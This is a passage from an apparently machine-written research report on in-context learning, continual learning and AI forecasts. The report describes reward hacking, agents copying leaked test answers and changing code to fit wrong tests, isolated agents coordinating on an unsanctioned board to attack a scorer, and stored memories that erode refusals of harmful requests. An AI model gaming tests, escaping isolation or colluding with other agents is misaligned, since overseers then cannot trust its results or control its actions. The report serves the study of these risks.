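A company that runs a model on its own servers can prevent outsiders from fine-tuning it freely. The company could also connect the model to databases of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Learning from context would then be an advantage, because the company could grant or withdraw the knowledge without retraining the model. Nobody can enforce these limits on a model whose weights anyone can download.

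### Working for the score

Reward hacking means raising a measure of success without achieving what it is meant to measure. It is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, but it can also happen when a model's weights are fixed, if the model keeps revising its work in response to feedback.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, demonstrated reward hacking from context alone, using college application essays. One copy of a model graded an essay and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. They repeated this five times for each of 23 essays, under four settings. Educated native speakers of English then graded every version using the same criteria. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's grades rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human grades fell.

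The inflated grades depended on the context. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw only one essay at a time, gave grades close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and the grader saw different amounts of the earlier exchange. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies with the same history come to share misreadings of the criteria. GPT-4's grades were also too high, but the effect was weaker and people's grades for its later essays rose. Both models are now very old. In a separate study from the same year, Alexander Pan and others had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic.

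Better models still have this problem. *COBALT* (2026) gave recent models incorrect test cases for programs they were writing, and in many cases the models changed their code to fit the wrong tests. This may not be misbehaviour, because a programmer might reasonably trust the tests. An earlier study reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026) had agents improve programs repeatedly, guided by an easily computed measure of quality. The measure improved without any improvement on the real task in 73.8% of cases on one benchmark and 46.8% on another. Some of these cases may be accidental, since an agent that tries many changes will keep some that only look better.

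*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows more directly how an agent can learn a shortcut. Agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. The solution was hidden but could be found. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often discovered the shortcut only after winning and losing several games. Once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never used it.

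A simpler explanation for the hacking that the study calls "addictive" is that the agents remembered where the solution was. A good continual learner should keep using a useful method once it finds one. The same ability lets Astra work out the rules of a game in ARC-AGI-3. Whether this ability leads to cheating depends on what the environment makes possible and on whether training makes the model avoid unintended methods.

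*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes another example, in which agents came across the answers by accident. They had access to a folder where earlier tests had left their results, and some opened the files, found the expected answer and copied it. The researchers discovered this because the test happened to include a case that no honest agent could pass, and these agents passed it. Testers could include such cases on purpose.

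Agents can also pass what they find to each other. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the test's scorer worked, while OpenAI's technical report attributed it to a swarm of its agents. Any message an agent read became part of its context, so one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did without retraining. But these totals don't show how much the agents learned from one another, because agents built on similar models and given similar tasks might have arrived at the same plan separately. Repeating the test in a sealed environment with the board switched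 off would be one way to find out.

### When experience makes an agent less safe

An agent that keeps notes can carry a bad strategy from one task to the next. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this can happen without an attacker. The agent stores the interactions that earned good feedback, retrieves the ones that resemble its current task, and uses them as a guide.

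*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds and tested its safety every ten. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 50. It then granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and came to connect refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The test had only ten questions, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

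They also wrote 40 sets of past experiences for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance, then gave each agent a new request. In one case, a medical agent's earlier patients had been satisfied with reassurance and breathing exercises, and the agent offered the same to someone who had been shot. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave unsafe responses 71.8% of the time on average with these experiences, and never without them. Since people wrote the experiences to contain a misleading pattern, the figure measures how readily models follow such a pattern, not how often one would arise in practice.

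In another experiment, Shao and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B build its own memories by fixing ordinary software bugs for three rounds and writing down useful strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this experience and 54.4% with its strategies in context. Many of its attempts failed, but the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code still rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

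Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested agents built on seven models on three safety benchmarks after the agents had stored experience from harmless tasks only. The agents carried out a larger share of harmful requests in all 21 comparisons, with increases of about 2 to 14 percentage points.

Longer prompts can also change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. These are the percentages of harmful requests that agents carried out in a web browser:

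| Model | No experience | Stored experience | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra instructions made little difference, so the content of the memories must have caused most of the increase. Memories of successful work contain many examples of how to complete a task but few of when to decline one. Retrieving more of these memories at once made the agents even less safe.

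Part of the increase comes from greater competence, though. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases where stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, the memories had mainly helped the agent format its commands correctly, so it could finish a harmful task it had previously failed to complete. These made up 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated household, but only 9% in the browser.

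Storing examples of refusals as well is one remedy. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also completed fewer harmless ones. Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Memory systems that select lessons by their effect on performance, as RIKA does, may not help here. A habit of granting refunds raises the agent's ratings, so a system that judges lessons by ratings would keep it. The system would need a separate measure of safety. Removing the memories substantially reduced unsafe behaviour in *MemEvoBench* (2026), but the agent then loses any useful knowledge they contained.

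### What a safety test can establish

When Gemini was given the harmful financial advice as documents, 4 of its 640 answers were harmful. When the same advice was presented as Gemini's own replies, the rate was 30.6%. A tester who used only documents would have put the true rate below about 1.6% by a standard calculation, which would be correct for prompts of that kind. Collecting more answers to those prompts would have made the estimate more precise but would not have revealed the higher rate.

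Testers can't try every context. If each of 20 documents may be present or absent, there are more than a million possible combinations, even before their order or presentation changes. A low rate of harm in testing therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in contexts that differ from those tested. The same is true of skills, because a model that fails a biology test without documents may pass it with them.

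Testers can respond by making the contexts as demanding as possible. To learn what a model could do with dangerous knowledge, they can give it the best documents available, as O'Brien and colleagues did on a small scale. To test its inclinations, they can present harmful examples as the model's own past behaviour. These methods estimate the worst case much better than a question alone. The estimate still depends on which contexts the testers choose, and before Liu and colleagues' study, a tester might not have thought to compare documents with past replies.

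Providers also control much of what enters a context and how the model treats it. Liu and colleagues added a system message telling Gemini to treat the supplied material as untrusted evidence. A system message is an instruction from the operator that takes priority over the user's text. Prompts that asked Gemini to continue the harmful pattern succeeded 40% to 56% of the time without the message, but failed in all 105 trials in each of four conditions with it. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the result doesn't show that the message would stop an attacker who adapted to it.

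Filtering is harder when no single item looks dangerous. Each memory in Zhao and colleagues' experiments was harmless by itself, so a filter that checked them one at a time would probably have let them all through. Shumailov and colleagues similarly argue that a user can assemble a forbidden idea from permitted facts.

A provider can instead test an agent with its current memory loaded, and repeat the test as the memory grows, much as it would retest a model after a weight update. The timing of these tests matters because a single experience can change an agent's behaviour. The customer-service agent would have passed a safety test at round 50, but by the next test, at round 60, its safety had collapsed.

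## What does the evidence imply for forecasts of AI that adapts on its own?

Forecasts of AI that learns a job by doing it depend partly on whether context is enough or the weights have to change. Well-informed people give dates for such AI from 2026 to the mid-2030s, but they often define it differently.

### Four views of learning on the job

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that large-scale training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, meaning many copies of an AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners. He described in-context learning as similar to human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He saw a good chance that a single model that keeps learning on the job would arrive within a year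 or two, though he expected to get most of the way without one.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave continual learning a more central place on Patel's podcast of 25 November 2025. He said that people lack a great deal of knowledge and instead "rely on continual learning." He pictured a superintelligence as an eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He thinks the obstacle is that models generalise worse than people, who learn from less data and without anyone scoring each attempt.

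Patel considers the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that human-level continual learning "may take another 5 to 10 years of further progress". He describes a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that each lab prepares its slides differently and most jobs contain many such small judgements, so building a training process for each one isn't worth the money.

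Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was the most optimistic of the four. In December 2025, he predicted that "probably continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in the following year, according to *Perspectives on continual learning*, a survey of AI safety researchers that also collects public forecasts.

By December 2026, no leading developer was known to have released a model that updates its own weights from its daily work. In August, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still described such models as something to come. In the autumn, Inc. Russia reported that the startup Trajectory had raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million. Its platform automatically retrains openly available models on feedback from a customer's work, a service that would attract few buyers if models already learned from their own mistakes.

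Douglas may have had something weaker in mind, since he didn't define "satisfying". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in February 2026 that notes and context would solve the problem well enough, and that this would be clear within the year. Some support comes from the writer Dean Ball, who reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while planning one project, recalled a data problem from an unrelated project two months earlier and allowed for it. But *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a stored note about apples when it was irrelevant. The best gain on Continual Learning Bench in June was 25.4%, which is real learning but hard to call a solution.

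### How much work fits in a context?

Suppose a job produces 30,000 tokens of text a day. A context of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of it, far more than the six months many employees need to become useful. The text would take up about 60 megabytes, but a model needs much more memory than that to process it.

Each layer of an ordinary transformer computes a key and a value, which are lists of numbers, for every token. The model uses the key to determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value to pass on its information. The software stores both in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

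Take an illustrative model with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (separate sets of keys and values). Each key or value has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. The cache then needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. For 15 million tokens, this comes to about 4.9 terabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips has roughly 14 terabytes of fast memory, so one agent's work history would occupy about a third of it.

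Designers can halve this to 2.5 terabytes by storing each number in one byte. Keeping only the last few thousand tokens in 60 of the 80 layers would reduce it further, to about 0.6 terabytes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes another method, Context-Folding, which trains an agent to carry out subtasks in separate branches and keep only a short summary of each. The agent then needs about a tenth as much active context.

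Other designs replace the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. Titans, from Google Research, has a small extra network that stores surprising inputs by adjusting its weights during use. A successor called Hope scored above 90% on a reasoning test with 10 million tokens, after fine-tuning. Ordinary transformers still did better at finding single facts in a long text, as expected, since a fixed memory has to discard details. Both designs change some weights, so they fall between in-context learning and retraining. If every customer's copy had different weights, a provider would lose much of the efficiency of serving many customers at once.

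The figure of 500 days depends even more on what the agent has to record. Epoch AI estimates that a person at work reads about 30,000 tokens a day and thinks the equivalent of another 60,000, which it rounds to 100,000 in total. For screenshots, it assumes two images a second at 250 tokens each. These assumptions give very different capacities:

| Context length | Text, 30,000 tokens a day | Text, 100,000 tokens a day | Screenshots |
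|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 days | 10 days | 33 minutes |
| 15 million tokens | 500 days | 150 days | 8.3 hours |
| 10 billion tokens | 900 years | 270 years | 231 days without a break |

A context that holds 500 days of text would therefore hold about one working day of screenshots. Six months of screen recordings (125 working days of eight hours each) would need 1.8 billion tokens and, in the illustrative model, about 590 terabytes. Few jobs need two images a second, so this is close to a worst case. But an agent that keeps only text may lose information that nobody thought to write down.

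Epoch AI's analysis, which uses the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro as its example, found that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, a limit of one million tokens would reach 15 million in under ten months and 10 billion in less than three years. But the context lengths of commercial models have recently grown much more slowly. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, could already handle about 2 million tokens, as Transformer notes, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 could handle one million in early 2026. Google also built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could handle 10 million tokens but didn't release it because it cost too much to run.

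Amodei told Patel that longer contexts are an engineering problem, not a research problem. He may well be right about storage, but it is less clear that models can use what they store. Epoch AI reports that models running a simulated vending business sometimes went off course and lost large sums long before their contexts were full. Amodei suggested that such decline may occur when developers train a model on short contexts and then sell it with long ones. If so, training on longer contexts would fix it, though at a higher cost.

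### Skills that nobody can practise a thousand times

Patel's more recent argument, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), would hold even if context were unlimited. AI has improved fastest in mathematics and coding, and the usual explanation is that a program can check the answers. Patel points out that a program can also check whether an agent bought the right item online, yet agents have been much slower to master ordinary computer use.

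He thinks this is largely because developers can't easily replay such tasks. They can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project and compare the results, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents sent through the same checkout. They can build imitation websites instead, but this takes a lot of work. Progress is slower only in relative terms, since Amodei said scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, rose from roughly 15% to between 65% and 70% in about fifteen months.

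Being able to replay a task matters because models need so much practice. Patel estimates that they learn from training data about a millionth as efficiently as a person does. With a thousand attempts from the same starting point, a training program can identify which actions tend to lead to success. Nobody can replay an election campaign, a court case or a new business. Each may take years, and the result doesn't show which of many decisions mattered.

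An agent might still learn such a skill in context while doing the job. Patel replies that the agent loses what it learned when the session ends, unless that learning is trained into the weights. He estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve users, and that this use currently does little to improve the models.

Like Byrnes, he doesn't think notes can make up for this. In his August essay, he imagines a series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries it once and leaves notes for the next. No student will play well on the first try, however long the series. The example is a good one for physical skills, but those are where written instructions help least. Notes on how a client likes contracts drafted would help the next lawyer a lot. An agent with a long context can also keep the full record of earlier attempts, which the students can't.

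Amodei made a similar point about programming after Patel suggested that coding agents do well because the code itself serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei answered that a model can read in a whole codebase and so learn in one session what takes a new employee six months. They largely agree about programming but disagree about how much of other jobs anyone has written down or could write down.

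### Can broad training produce a general learner?

Amodei responds to the argument about practice by saying that developers don't need to cover every skill. By his account, OpenAI's GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of literary text and didn't generalise well to other kinds, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and generalised better. He also recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it roughly fit a line to them, though it had never seen that exact problem. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as developers add more kinds of task. A model trained this way could then learn politics or business within a session, without having practised either.

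The inefficiency of training would matter much less in that case, because developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Amodei places training somewhere between evolution and a human lifetime of learning, since a model starts from random weights, while people are born with brains that evolution has shaped.

Sutskever accepts this comparison for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years, but not for mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Since people learn these efficiently too, he concludes that they probably have a better general method of learning. But evolution could also have produced a general method, and broad training might produce one in a model. His argument is stronger against the idea that people merely start with useful knowledge.

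Patel takes Amodei's own remark about context lengths as a warning. Patel asks why training on office tasks should prepare a model to build a company if training on short contexts doesn't prepare it for long ones. Amodei was explaining one technical problem, and Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

In a comment under Patel's December essay, someone who evidently helped write the scenario *AI 2027* gives a different reply. Even if each agent learns slowly, a company could have tens of thousands of copies at work. Together they could notice a missing skill, collect data, build practice environments and retrain the model. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn the job sooner. Because this method retrains the model, its success wouldn't show that in-context learning is enough. The commenter also concedes that the method fails for skills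 such as winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

### What the results of 2026 favour

The rise from below 1% to nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 within a year seems to support Amodei, since the models' weights stayed fixed during play. But Patel's argument also implies rapid progress on this kind of task, which developers can imitate and replay as often as they like.

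Such a result may settle little, as an example with made-up probabilities shows. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that broad training produces general learning within a session. She would have given a nearly perfect score in 2026 a 90% chance if it does, and a 60% chance if it doesn't, because companies can practise on similar games. Seeing the score should then raise her 50% to only 60%. A success that she had given a 60% chance if broad training produces general learning, and a 10% chance if it doesn't, would instead raise her 50% to 86%.

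Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has a wider set of observations. In January, its author described ten tasks that AI might or might not manage by the end of the year, and in August she checked its progress. AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, with systems scoring full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a bit ahead in game play. It was roughly on track in organising events, but she judged that it was still far from planning a wedding for 100 guests, and she wasn't sure it could manage a child's birthday party.

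This is broadly what Patel would expect, since nobody can hold the same wedding a thousand times. But ten tasks is a small sample, and weddings also require reliability and good judgement, which may be the real difficulty.

The author includes games because they show whether an agent can improve over several hours of play. She thinks the fairest way to compare agents with people is by the computation each needs to reach the same level. She estimates that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a leading model about 4 × 10¹¹ per token. A child who plays for 50 hours would use as much computation as a model that processes 450 million tokens. By this measure, she finds Claude considerably more efficient than a ten-year-old at learning Pokémon. The comparison leaves out the model's training, which probably included a good deal of text about Pokémon.

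Slay the Spire 2, a newer game, is a better test. Her harder prediction was that an agent would match a top player after 50 hours of practice. In the project she found, agents won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest level and none of 21 at a slightly harder one, even with a harness built for the game. The agents probably didn't get 50 hours of practice, so the result is some evidence against expert-level learning in context but doesn't prove that it's impossible.

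The modest gains on Continual Learning Bench and the incomplete recovery in *AdaExploreBench* give more support to Patel and Sutskever. Sequences of related tasks resemble a job more than separate games do, though neither test lasts for months.

### How timelines treat continual learning

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, are among the other forecasters quoted in *Perspectives on continual learning*. Their forecasts look further apart than they are, because the milestones differ:

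| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | December 2025 | Continual learning solved in a satisfying way | 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | AI as good as a video editor with six months on the job | One to three years, as a 50/50 hunch |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | AI that learns any office job as easily as a person | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | June 2025 | The same | 50% by 2032 |
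| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents without their current faults, including this one | About a decade |

The survey was small, and its organisers call it fairly low-effort. Five of seven respondents gave less than a 50% chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years. One of those five gave 40%, but would have given a 65% chance of working prototypes that were not widely used because of cost, reliability or security. Four of six respondents thought the first AI able to do most of the world's paid work would more likely than not be a continual learner.

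For those four, slow progress on continual learning would probably delay that kind of AI too. Amodei and Mowshowitz don't treat continual learning as a requirement for transforming the economy. Amodei thinks existing methods are enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue, so his economic forecast could hold even if he is wrong about when AI will learn on the job.

In *AI 2027*, AI systems gain continual learning in stages, through updates to their weights. By early 2027, the leading company updates its model's weights every day. Later that year, AI systems that speed up research help to find a more efficient way of learning. A commenter on Patel's essay expects all this to take longer than in the scenario, but agrees that automating research would bring a solution sooner. If a solution is ten years away at today's pace and automation makes research five times as fast, it is two years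 away. Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has defeated people for decades. The commenter replies that the automated researcher only has to speed up the usual work of coding and running experiments.

The AI Futures Model, a later quantitative forecast from the group behind *AI 2027*, relies heavily on time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the AI completes in half of its attempts. Continual learning affects such a forecast only indirectly, because time-horizon tests start each task fresh and a model can improve on them without getting better at using experience from earlier tasks. But a task that takes a person several weeks requires a lot of learning along the way. If models can't do that learning in context, the trend should slow down as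 the tasks get longer.

Forecasters also disagree about what would follow. Patel thinks copies of an AI that learn different jobs and pool their knowledge could together become a superintelligence. But he doesn't expect the first company to get there to pull far ahead of its competitors. He predicts that early versions will be limited, that other companies will soon copy them, and that the millionth AI consultant will learn little that the others haven't.

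### What would move a forecast

An experiment in real workplaces would be much more informative than another game. Researchers could place agents in twenty small companies for six months, then bring in a fresh copy of the same model at each company, with access to all the company's documents but not to the first agent's history. If the experienced agents did much better, they would have learned something that nobody had written down. A third group of agents, whose weights were updated weekly, would show how much the first group had failed to learn from context alone.

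Forecasters should move their dates earlier if new models gain much more from the same experience, recover fully after conditions change, and stay accurate over tens of millions of tokens at a price companies will pay. A clear improvement at tasks that nobody can replay, such as running that wedding, would be stronger evidence than another jump in mathematics. If a leading company updated its models from daily use without damaging their old skills, that would also bring the date forward, but through retraining rather than in-context learning.

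Forecasts of AI that adapts on its own should move later if new models start each job better than earlier models did but improve no more while doing it. They should also move later if models remain unreliable on long tasks despite much more training on short ones, which would support Patel's reading of Amodei's remark.

The launch of a product labeled "continual learning" should not by itself change forecasts much, because Patel already expected one in 2026 and still kept his estimate of five to ten years. Fast progress on tasks that are easy to describe should also count for somewhat less. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than its author had predicted. She didn't automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, partly because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.
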